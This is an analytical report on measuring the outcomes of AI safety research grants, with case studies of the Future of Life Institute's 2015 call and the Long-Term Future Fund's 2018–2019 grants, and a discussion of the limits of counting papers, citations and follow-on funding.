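# Assessing the outcomes of targeted AI safety grants

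## What a targeted grant is meant to change, and how that can be measured

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody intended. AI companies do some of this work. Universities, nonprofits and independent researchers also contribute, and many of them depend on grants from philanthropic foundations and, more recently, governments. An open grant scheme lets researchers propose whatever they think is worth doing, while a targeted call invites applications on problems the funder has chosen, often because it thinks too few people work on them.

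Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* of early 2025 offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research in 21 named areas. Grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million. Stars marked the funder's favourite topics, and daggers marked those that would face a higher bar. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so earlier documents use the old name.

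In a retrospective evaluation, the funder or an outsider looks at grants that have already been paid out and assesses what they achieved. The main obstacle to this in AI safety is the gap between what a grant buys and what the funder wants.

### From the award to lower risk

A grant pays for salaries, computing time and perhaps the first year of a new organisation, but the funder's aim is to reduce the chance of catastrophe. Suppose it awards a university team $400,000 to build a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity and flags when the model is about to do something harmful (one of the 21 areas in the 2025 call was of this kind). After a year, the team publishes a paper with its code. Other researchers try the method and cite the paper. An AI developer then runs the monitor on a model it sells, and the monitor eventually stops an action that would have done real damage.

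The process therefore has six stages: award, researchers' time, output, notice by others, use, and lower risk. Evaluators call this kind of account a theory of change, and the UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluation for British civil servants, lists writing one among the first steps of an evaluation. The process can fail at any stage. The team may produce nothing, write a good paper that nobody at a developer reads, or build a monitor that a developer installs but that misses the one case that matters.

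Each of the common measures of success observes one stage of this chain.

| Measure | What the evaluator counts | Stage observed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Publications that came out of the grant | Output |
| Citations | Later papers that refer to those publications | Notice by others |
| Follow-on funding | Money the grantee later raises, from other funders or the same one | Notice by others (here, by funders) |
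| Retention | Share of funded people still working on AI safety after a stated time | Researchers' time, after the grant has ended |
| Uptake | Use of a funded result by AI developers or by the bodies that test their models | Use |

Follow-on funding needs careful interpretation because AI safety has so few funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest based partly on best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety grants at about $400 million and the next largest funder's at $60 million. A grantee's follow-on funding may well come from the organisation that made the first grant, in which case it mostly reflects the same judgement as before.

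Funders also report how much they have given, which measures only the first stage. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) partly credits the 2025 call for the rise in the funder's technical AI safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made over 200 of them. This is good evidence that the call found people to fund, but it doesn't show what they did with the money. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 update from Coefficient Giving, the head of its AI safety grantmaking calls the dollar figures a proxy and says that moving money is not the goal.

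None of the measures in the table captures the last stage. Progress on lead poisoning, another cause that Coefficient Giving funds, can be measured with blood tests. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that lead in people's blood had fallen by roughly 30%. A lower probability of an AI catastrophe cannot be measured this way, because the catastrophe has not happened and there is only one world to observe. For goals of this kind (the funder's own example is the risk of global catastrophe from bioterrorism), Coefficient Giving relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking instead of formal cost-effectiveness estimates for each grant. Uptake of a safety method does not show that risk has fallen either, because a developer can adopt a method that does not work, and the false confidence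 may leave everyone worse off than before.

### What would have happened anyway

Every measure in the table counts what happened after a grant. To work out how much of that the grant caused, an evaluator also needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the funder had not made the grant. If the team with the monitor would have found the same $400,000 elsewhere within a month, the grant changed almost nothing, even though the team produced a paper. The UK Government guidance separates the tracking of benefits, which records changes regardless of their cause, from impact evaluation, which estimates how much of the change the programme caused.

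Attribution means deciding how much of a result to credit to one grant or funder. It is hard when several causes contribute to the same result, as they did when giving grew from $46 million to $157 million. In the same year as the call, the funder simplified its approval process for these grants, and better AI models had made experimental safety work easier. No one knows how much the giving would have grown without the call. Elsewhere in the letter, Coefficient Giving lists its support for the late trials of R21, a malaria vaccine, among its biggest successes, but adds in a footnote that one of its own programme officers, who helped invent the vaccine as a graduate student, deserves far more of the credit than the later funding does.

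### The average grant and the last one

A funding call can have excellent average results and still be a poor use of additional money. Suppose a funder ranks its applicants and spends $10 million on the best 20, at $500,000 each. Some years later, AI developers are using ten results from these grants, an average of one per $1 million. But eight of the ten came from the top half of the ranking. With a budget of $5 million, the funder would have made only those top ten grants and still had the eight results. The second $5 million added only two, at $2.5 million each. The last ten grants are the marginal grants, the ones the funder made only because of the last money added to the budget. A donor deciding whether to add another $5 million should expect about two more used results, or fewer, rather than the five implied by the average.

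This gap can narrow when we count only the results that depended on the call, because strong applicants often have other offers. If four of the eight results in the top half would have appeared without the call, while both in the bottom half depended on it, then the call caused four results in the top half at $1.25 million each and two in the bottom half at $2.5 million each. The top half still produced twice as many results per dollar, compared with four times as many in the raw counts.

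In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, mainly to individuals and new projects, showed donors what additional money would fund. Its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and fund those above a threshold. They ranked six months of applications by score, worked out which would pass at different budgets, and published fictional grants typical of each level. With only $100,000 to spend, the fund might still pay a highly recommended computer science graduate $55,000 to study new ways in which AI models fail. With $10 million, it would also fund weaker applications, such as $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not find especially valuable. The scores are forecasts, not results, and the managers admit that they are precise only near the threshold. Still, an additional donation goes to projects near the threshold rather than to the fund's average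 or best project.

Some grantmakers think it is a mistake to focus on marginal grants. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, by a member of the funder's technical team, argues that the job is not mainly about deciding borderline applications. The chief executive's letter supports this from experience, describing many of the funder's best grants as "deeply inframarginal", meaning so far above the line that almost any budget would have covered them. These grants existed because staff had first recruited a founder or nearly built the organisation themselves. Where that is true, ranking a fixed set of applications misses most of what the funder did. Marginal results bear on whether to make a call bigger, while its total results, compared with what would have happened without it, bear on whether to run one at all.

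### Growth or relabelling

A call aimed at a gap should also increase work on the named problem. It may not, because researchers can relabel what they were already doing. Someone who has spent years on inputs that fool image classifiers can describe their next paper as a study of jailbreaks (inputs that get a language model past its safety training) and change little else. The proposal would fit the call and other researchers would cite the paper, but the gap would be as wide as before. A funder noticed this kind of relabelling around a 2015 call by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

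Most of the systematic evidence comes from other sciences. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) compared what health researchers promised in project descriptions with what they later published. The European Union wanted its health programme to move from laboratory biology towards patients and health systems, and the project descriptions did shift that way. Basic biomedical projects were one of several comparably large groups in the programme that began in 2007, but made up under 5% of the total in its successor. The resulting papers shifted in the same direction but by less, and basic biology kept a substantial share. Relabelling would produce such a gap, but Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues point out other possible causes, including that applied projects still rest on basic work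 and that journals reward it. Either way, an evaluator should not take the topics of funded proposals as proof that a field has moved.

Researchers who do change topics may also do so only briefly. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched 10,475 British recipients of targeted and open grants in physics, engineering and bioscience and followed the topics of their papers before, during and after the grant. Recipients of targeted grants changed topics more, but both groups tended to drift back towards their old interests when the funding ended. An evaluator who counts papers in the last year of a grant would therefore record growth that may be gone a few years later, which is a good reason to also measure whether researchers keep working on the topic after the grant.

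The Swedish study *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) measured how closely researchers' topics matched those of targeted calls. Applicants moved towards a call's topic more than similar researchers who had not applied, but rejected applicants moved about as much as funded ones. Perhaps writing the application was enough to turn people towards the problem, in which case the call influenced even those it didn't fund. Or perhaps applicants were already heading that way, and the call had no effect on their direction. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have separated these explanations. Comparing funded with rejected applicants would show no effect on direction in either case, so an evaluator could not tell from that comparison whether the call had succeeded or failed.

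It is more promising to check everything a researcher publishes, not only the papers that credit the grant. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a Research on Research Institute (RoRI) study of programmes in Norway and Switzerland, takes this approach. A researcher has changed topic if papers on the new topic displace papers on old ones. If the full list of publications looks much as it did before the grant, the researcher has probably just given the same kind of work a new label.

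Sometimes nobody suitable applies. In 2026, Coefficient Giving staff reported in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that many critical gaps had drawn no good applications, and that they had closed a call for applications to free up time to seek out founders themselves. An evaluation that starts from the list of grants would miss those gaps.

### The time lag

The time lag is the delay between a grant and when its results can be judged. Projects under the 2025 call were typically expected to last six months to two years. Papers appear during the project or soon after; Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues allowed two years when they matched American health grants to publications. Citations take longer, and uptake takes longer still, because a developer has to hear of a method, trust it and fit it into a working system.

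Papers are available first because they come early in the chain, but this also makes them weak evidence, since most of what could go wrong would happen later. A developer's use of a result is stronger evidence because the result has already made it through every earlier stage. That evidence takes longer to arrive, though, and by then more people have contributed to the result, so it is harder to tell how much of it is due to the grant.

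Early measures can also miss a success. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and a review at that point would have found very little. MATS now runs cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. However, the funder picked this example with hindsight and did not present it alongside the small grants of that period whose projects stayed small.

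Funders cannot wait for the late evidence before making new grants. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. A two-year project that began in the summer of 2025 will still be running at the end of 2026, when all of that money will have been committed.

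Seven sets of grants have public records that allow a closer look, and each offers a different kind of evidence to test. For the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call, the evidence is papers, citations and a co-funder's review. For the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 and 2019 grants, it is an outsider's ratings. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for tests of AI agents provides evidence on uptake, Manifund (a platform where donors fund projects publicly) on follow-on funding, and training stipends and fellowships on retention. The Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and the stipends were not targeted calls in the strict sense, but they are useful for what outsiders can check in their records. Targeted calls at the US National Institutes of Health are unrelated to AI, but they allow a comparison of winners with near-miss applicants, who scored just below the funding line. The UK's Alignment Project is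 too recent to have late results, so it is a test of whether a funder can plan its evaluation before those results arrive.

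## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call: papers, citations and a co-funder's review

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and many leading AI researchers signed it. Elon Musk then gave the Institute $10 million for this research, and the Institute invited proposals for the first $6 million. Open Philanthropy followed the process closely and added $1,186,000 of its own. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that co-founded Open Philanthropy, explained that decision in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which describes the call as the first formal one in AI safety.

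According to the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the results, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 of nearly 300 applicants won grants. The applicants had asked for $105 million in total, and the Institute awarded about $7 million. Thirty-two awards went to research projects, four to conferences and teaching, and the largest by far, $1.5 million, to an AI policy centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford. The topics ranged from mathematical proofs about AI software to liability law and autonomous weapons. Francesca Rossi, one of the winners, said the programme filled a gap in international funding.

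The grant total is slightly uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* gives $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to $6.7 million. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the institute's current web page for the call, gives $6.5 million. The calculations below use $7 million.

### Who reviewed the call, and what they asked

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy promised to track the projects' papers and conference talks and to write publicly about their progress, but warned that it did not expect to know with confidence how well they were succeeding. It published its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) a year and a half into the projects. The update remains one of the few detailed public reviews of an AI safety call.

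The co-funder's staff asked whether they had been able to help run the call as they had hoped, and what difference this had made. They asked how good the best, average and marginal projects were, and whether the call had helped the field grow. They also tried to work out which projects existed because of their own money and how those had turned out. These questions distinguish the success of the whole call from the effect of one funder's contribution, which is impossible with only a list of publications.

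The people answering had helped run the call. Daniel Dewey, who rated the projects, had been closely involved in administering it for the Institute. He was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, and later joined Open Philanthropy. Howie Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact during the call and had helped redesign about ten projects' budgets. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, had sat on the review panel. Staff at the Future of Life Institute read the review before publication. Open Philanthropy had also gone on to fund the Institute itself, as Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* records.

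In 2015 GiveWell also disclosed that one applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy, and that five had worked for or been associated with the Future of Humanity Institute.

As insiders, the reviewers knew where the funding cutoff fell and which proposals had nearly failed, neither of which an outsider could have reconstructed from public records. But when they rated the quality of the projects, they were judging their own choices. They were candid in places. Lempel, for example, thought the results justified the money but was less confident that they justified the substantial time he had spent. The reviewers also left most projects unnamed to avoid unfairly harming anyone's reputation. This probably let them write more frankly, but it means that nobody else can check the ratings against the projects.

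### How the projects fared

Open Philanthropy sorted most of the projects into groups.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 | Would they have happened without the call? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow | No view given |
| 9 others | Promising enough that it might have funded them directly | Unlikely |
| 6 on policy and strategy | It would probably not have funded them directly | Somewhat likely, for at least some |
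| 8 by people or organisations in the effective altruism community | Possible minor benefits from being grouped with the other projects | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
| 2 for the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | Likely to be valuable; it later funded both itself | No view given |

Many early AI safety researchers and funders belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The groups in the table add up to 29, so at least eight of the 37 projects were not described.

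The nine promising projects matter most for judging the call, because they are the only group that Open Philanthropy thought was both good and dependent on the call. If the top four also depended on it, the number rises to 13, about a third of the total, which would be a respectable result for a first attempt in a new field. But Dewey had little confidence in these judgements, because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. They were also judgements of promise, made halfway through projects that mostly lasted three years.

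The eight projects from the effective altruism community show how a call can pay for good work and still change little. These applicants already cared about AI risk, and many had other sources of support. One project on the Institute's list, AI Impacts, was already studying when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow when it received the award. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute to carry the project to September 2015 and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute for the year after. Together the two grants would pay for one part-time researcher. Without the larger grant, that year's work might have stopped, or it might have continued with money from someone else. To judge which was more likely, an evaluator would need to know what other funding the project could have raised that summer.

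For the field as a whole, Open Philanthropy cited the Institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. It offered these numbers as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered AI safety ideas, a more modest use than treating them as a measure of progress.

The counts come from the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), and they seem less reliable when checked against its details. The report's list of publications has just over 40 entries, including a technical report, a working paper and several preprints, which had not been peer-reviewed. Only 18 of the 37 grants have an entry, although some of the others paid for events or teaching, which would not be expected to produce papers. According to the report's text, the grants funded 15 workshops, so most of the 87 counted were events that grantees only attended.

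The call may have had its largest effect on other funders. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) included some language similar to the Institute's in a call for proposals. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the grantees, had argued for including it, and Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF official had contacted him partly because of the open letter. Open Philanthropy's staff also suspected that the publicity around the Institute's call was linked to a programme on "explainable" AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but they had no specific evidence.

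Government agencies have far more money than the Institute did, so even a small change in their priorities could outweigh everything the 37 projects produced. But if the NSF story is correct, much of the credit belongs to the open letter, which came before the grants and did not depend on them. Interviews with the officials who drafted the two programmes could have settled whether the grants played any part. Without such interviews, the influence on government remains a plausible guess, and an evaluator should not count it among the call's results.

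### Which projects the extra money paid for

Musk had capped his contribution at $6 million, so some projects could go ahead only with more money. When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 eventual winners were below the funding cutoff. These are the marginal grants, and funders can rarely count them.

In 2015 the staff thought it very unlikely that the call would have funded these projects without their money, but by 2017 they were less sure. The panel might have funded some of them by cutting everyone's budget, in which case Open Philanthropy's money had partly paid for larger grants to projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Some of the eight might also have found funding elsewhere. GiveWell had recorded this possibility in 2015 but did not treat it as a major concern, because Open Philanthropy also wanted the call as a whole to go well and did not want rejection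 to discourage talented applicants.

The staff concluded from the grantees' first-year reports that six of the eight projects had gone fairly well and that two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy did not publish the same rating for the 29 projects above the line, so readers cannot tell whether the marginal projects did worse than the rest, which was one of the questions the review was meant to answer. The grantees also wrote their reports while depending on the Institute for their next payment.

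Amodei had argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to drop out after the first round. Ten of them advanced and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff also thought it reasonable to attribute those four largely to their involvement. They did not say whether any of the four were among the eight, so Open Philanthropy could claim credit for between eight and 12 projects in total.

A persuasive panel member mostly changes which projects win, whereas extra money lets the panel fund more of them. If Amodei had not taken part, the panel would probably have given the same money to other applicants. His contribution was therefore the difference in quality between the four winners and the proposals they displaced, and nobody knows how good the displaced proposals would have been.

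The Institute and its co-funder, Open Philanthropy, described the results very differently. On a Future of Life Institute podcast about 2016, one speaker said the money had made "an enormous impact" because the field had been so short of funds and people. Open Philanthropy thought its own effect on the wider benefits was probably relatively small, since the call would have gone ahead without it. Both could be right, because the podcast speaker was comparing the whole programme with no programme, while Open Philanthropy was comparing a $7 million programme with a $6 million one.

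### Why cost per project and cost per paper mislead

Dividing Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 by eight gives a cost of about $148,000 per marginal project. Dividing the whole $7 million by 43 gives about $163,000 per paper. Comparing the two makes it seem as if Open Philanthropy's money bought a whole project for less than the programme's average cost per paper.

The first figure is just the size of a typical grant. The average award, excluding the Oxford centre, was about $145,000, so any eight projects of ordinary size would have cost roughly $148,000 each, whatever their results. The figure would help someone budget another call, but it doesn't measure outcomes.

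The cost per paper depends heavily on the cutoff date for counting papers. The 43 papers were those published by the end of 2016, when many projects still had more than a year of work left. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) adds 33 papers from 2017. If the Institute counted none of them twice, the total rises to 76 and the cost per paper falls from $163,000 to about $92,000. It falls because researchers had more time to finish and publish their work, not because the programme became more efficient.

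This measure also favours fields and groups that write many short papers. Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of reliable AI, received $250,000. The Future of Life Institute credits at least six entries on its 2016 list to that grant, or about $42,000 per entry. It credits two entries to the $1.5 million for Bostrom's centre, or $750,000 per entry, so the centre performed 18 times worse on this measure.

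Yet Stuart Armstrong wrote one of its two papers with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. The paper dealt with how to let people interrupt an AI system that learns from experience without distorting what it learns. Most of the centre's work was on policy, where a briefing to officials may matter more than an article. To judge whether the centre was worth six times as much as Fallenstein's project, an evaluator would have to read what each produced and find out who used it.

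### Did researchers change what they worked on?

In the review, Open Philanthropy also wrote that experience had made it "somewhat more concerned" that researchers might submit proposals nominally about AI safety and then carry on with work they would have done anyway. It did not name any such projects or say how many it had in mind.

The design of the call may have encouraged researchers to describe existing work in terms of safety. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than the staff said they would expect one graduate student to cost. The Institute had advised finalists that proposals for under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. A professor has little reason to reorganise a laboratory for that amount when it is much easier to redescribe part of an existing programme.

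Small budgets may also have deterred some well-suited researchers. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because the money was hardly worth the effort of applying. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy's staff suspected that this partly explained why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, is the method behind today's leading AI systems. Counting the winners' papers would not show that this work was missing.

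Evaluators can look for relabelling by checking dates. Most projects were due to start by September 2015. The Institute's 2016 list includes a paper on approximate probability calculations from Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford that was online in October 2015, so the group had almost certainly done most of the research before the grant began. The paper fits the funded proposal, which was for reasoning methods with guaranteed accuracy, and a funder might reasonably want to support a group already doing such work. But an evaluator should leave the paper out when estimating what the call changed, because the grant cannot have caused most of it.

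A better test would compare everything the grantees published in the years before and after the award, as the RoRI study of Norwegian and Swiss programmes does. Comparing topics automatically could be misleading, because a researcher can apply the same techniques to a new problem. Russell had been working since 1998 on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what they want. His group's best-known paper under the grant used the same family of methods, so a keyword comparison might classify it as a continuation of his earlier work. But in that paper the group argued that inferring what people want by watching them was inadequate for making AI systems safe, and proposed a different arrangement.

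People who know the field could make this distinction. An evaluator could give them papers from before and after the award, with dates and acknowledgements removed, and ask which addressed a safety problem named in the call. If they found as many such papers from before the award as after it, the grants probably changed little.

That would still not show what the grantees would have done without the money. The later papers of the more than 250 applicants who received nothing would provide a comparison, but an outsider would struggle to make it because Open Philanthropy said it could not share the rejected proposals. The comparison would also have to allow for the Swedish finding that rejected applicants moved towards a call's topic about as much as funded ones. It would need to include papers published after the grants ended, around 2018.

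The Future of Life Institute opened a second competition in December 2017, limited to safety problems connected with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks. It explained that it had narrowed the topic because research on nearer-term safety had become better established. A narrower topic also leaves applicants less room to relabel their existing work.

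### What ten years of citations add

When Open Philanthropy wrote its review, most of the papers were too new for citations to mean much. A decade later, we can see what happened to some of the ideas. Two well-known papers that list the Institute as a funder show the uses and limits of citations as evidence.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) came from Russell's group. Russell's award of $342,727, for a project on "value alignment", was the largest research grant apart from the Oxford centre. The paper is about how a machine can learn what a person wants when the person cannot write it down completely. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task as well as possible while the machine watches. The paper instead treats the problem as a two-player game with a human and a robot. Because both receive the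 same reward, which depends on preferences that only the human knows, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

They give an example in which the best way to do a task is not the best way to show a robot what you want. A human needs paperclips, worth 0.49 each to her, and staples, worth 0.51 each. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expected her to act this way would conclude that she strongly preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

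Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this can happen, and that a standard method for planning under uncertainty can solve the game in principle. In simulations of grid navigation, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert performances. The researchers acknowledged that the solution unrealistically assumes the human and robot have agreed on a strategy in advance.

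Other researchers developed the idea the grant had funded, and it lasted, at least as a line of academic research. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to compute solutions and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. By the time of an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, the approach was called "assistance games" and had led to further papers, including one on whether a robot would let a person switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a graduate student when the first paper appeared, was by then about to join the faculty at MIT.

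The other paper came from Percy Liang's group at Stanford, which had received $255,160 to work on predicting and detecting failures in AI systems. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from statistics to find which training examples were responsible for a model's prediction. An influence function uses the trained model to estimate how removing an example would change the prediction, because retraining the model without each one would be far too slow for thousands of examples. It calculates how the model's internal settings would shift if one example counted slightly more, and then how that shift would alter the prediction.

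In one test, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They had deliberately removed most of the children who had not returned, which left four children in the data, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions about many other children. The researchers picked one of these mistakes and calculated how much each patient in the training data had influenced it. Each of the four children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. Checking the model's settings directly had not revealed the problem.

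*Percy Liang*, a profile on the academic ranking site Academic Influence, lists 1,897 citations for this paper. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2017 Paper* (2026) ranks it ninth among the papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. It appeared online in March 2017, a month before Open Philanthropy's review and too late for the Institute's count of 43, so an evaluator using that count would have missed what may be the most cited paper the programme helped to fund.

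A single paper like this can dominate a programme's citation total. Suppose the programme's other 75 papers had 30 citations each, alongside this one's 1,897. The average would be about 55, almost twice the typical paper's count, and one grant would account for nearly half of the total. Funders who practise hits-based giving would expect this pattern, because they rely on a few large successes to make up for many modest results. The average is also a poor measure of how well the panel chose the other 36 projects, and a different decision about one applicant could have made the whole call look half as successful.

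It is also hard to tell how much credit the grant deserves. Koh and Liang thank two funders, the Future of Life Institute and Microsoft. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank the Institute, two sources of US defence research money, two Berkeley research centres and the NSF, which paid for Hadfield-Menell's fellowship. If every funder claimed the whole paper, the second paper would be counted six times. Dividing the credit equally would stop the double counting, but it would give the Institute a sixth of that paper without any evidence that it supplied a sixth of the money. Neither method shows whether the grant made a difference. The other five funders might have been enough to produce the same paper, or the Institute's call might have been the reason the group took up value alignment when it did. An evaluator could ask the researchers what they would have done without the Institute's money.

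Each citation also counts the same, whether the later paper depends entirely on the original result or cites it for another reason. Some later papers use influence functions as a tool, as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does with models that process language. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), as its title suggests, questions what the method tells us. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) discusses the Berkeley paper mainly to explain how its own setting differs.

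A paper's citation count also depends on how many researchers have a use for it. Liang's most cited paper on his Academic Influence profile, with 5,372 citations, presents over 100,000 reading questions for testing language software. Many researchers needed such a test, so many cited it. Tracing predictions back to training data likewise interests people who want to correct mislabelled data or explain a model's decisions, whether or not they care about catastrophic risk. Koh and Liang presented the method as a general tool for understanding and debugging models. Their citation count is good evidence that the grant supported useful machine learning research, but much weaker evidence that it narrowed a gap in AI safety. To judge that, an evaluator would have to read a sample of the citing papers and count those that used the method on a safety problem.

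Even a perfect count of papers and citations would not show how much Open Philanthropy achieved with its own $1,186,000. That depends on whether Liang's and Russell's projects were among the eight that would not have been funded without it. If they were not, Musk's money would have paid for them, and neither paper should count towards the return on Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy kept the names of the eight projects private, so outsiders cannot look up what they produced.

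## The Long-Term Future Fund's 2018–2019 grants: an outsider's ratings from public records

The Long-Term Future Fund published the names of its grantees, so anyone could look for what they had produced. Nuño Sempere (2021) did this for the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. In both rounds, the fund took open applications rather than issuing a targeted call, and gave small sums to speculative projects, some unrelated to AI. The rounds are still useful here because someone outside the fund reviewed them. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done so.

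*April 2019 grant recommendations* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) listed 23 grants totaling $923,150. The smallest was $10,000 for one person to learn current AI techniques before starting a doctorate. The largest was $150,000 in unrestricted funding for the Center for Applied Rationality. The list also included $26,250 for a one-day meeting on biological risks and $28,000 to give maths olympiad contestants copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction that teaches scientific reasoning.

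During that round the fund unexpectedly received a donation of about $715,000, equal to more than three-quarters of the total it later recommended in grants, and reopened applications for two weeks. The donor might reasonably ask whether the grants this money made possible did worse than the others, but Sempere could not answer that without the fund's ranking of the applications, which he did not have.

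### Rating a grant against expectations

Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, the last two being forums popular with people in this field. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He mostly did not contact them, partly to save effort and partly to see how much he could find out without their help. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose the fund gave for it, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed.

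Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He did not say which ones, but Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the review, was on the April list for $70,000. Sempere published his notes on two grants as examples but kept the rest private to spare the grantees, so readers have only totals for the other 23.

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
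|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell somewhat short | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

Rating grants against expectations lets a reviewer put a workshop and a mathematics project on the same scale, but the ratings are little evidence of how much either was worth. A project that slightly exceeds a modest goal gets the top rating, while an ambitious one that falls short may have done far more good. Of the 17 grants that Sempere could rate, six beat expectations, five met them and six fell short. Forecasts that were about right on average would produce a similar split whether or not the grants were valuable.

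The funder's expectations can also be unclear. In April 2019 the fund recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to limit an AI system's side effects on its surroundings. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, admired how Turner had taught himself the subject and published his ideas early. But he thought this line of research very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, and he recommended the grant only because other researchers he trusted were more hopeful. A good paper on side effects would therefore have met those researchers' expectations and possibly exceeded Habryka's, while good work on a different problem might have pleased Habryka more than them.

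### What the missing information does to the success rate

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. The success rate was 48% if all six grants with very little information failed, and 74% if they all succeeded. Measured by money, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%, because the six averaged about $48,000 each and the other 17 about $30,000. Including the five grants that Sempere did not rate widens the ranges to 39–79% of grants and 33–81% of the money.

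These bounds require no guess about the six missing grants. Leaving those six out would give a single figure of 65%, but that assumes grantees who are hard to find online succeed as often as those who are easy to find. Sempere at first leaned towards counting a grant as a failure if he found no information about it. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a few had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find. The true rate is therefore probably above 48%, though his review doesn't show how far above.

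A range this wide makes it very hard to compare funders. Suppose a second fund also made 23 grants, of which six couldn't be traced and the other 17 all succeeded. Its success rate would lie between 74% and 100%, and that range would still touch the Long-Term Future Fund's.

Narrowing the range takes little work. Each grant that moves out of the unknown category narrows it by about four percentage points, so six informative email replies would eliminate it. An evaluator with a few spare hours should spend them on the grantees who left no public trace, starting with the largest grants, before refining any existing ratings.

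### Seven cents a view

One of the two ratings Sempere published in detail was for a grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. When the fund recommended the $39,000 grant, his videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected.

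Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year. The figures he lists give about 8 cents a view, based on two grants of $39,000 ($78,000 in total) and nine videos at 107,000 views each (963,000 in total). If Miles received only the one grant, the cost falls to 4 cents a view.

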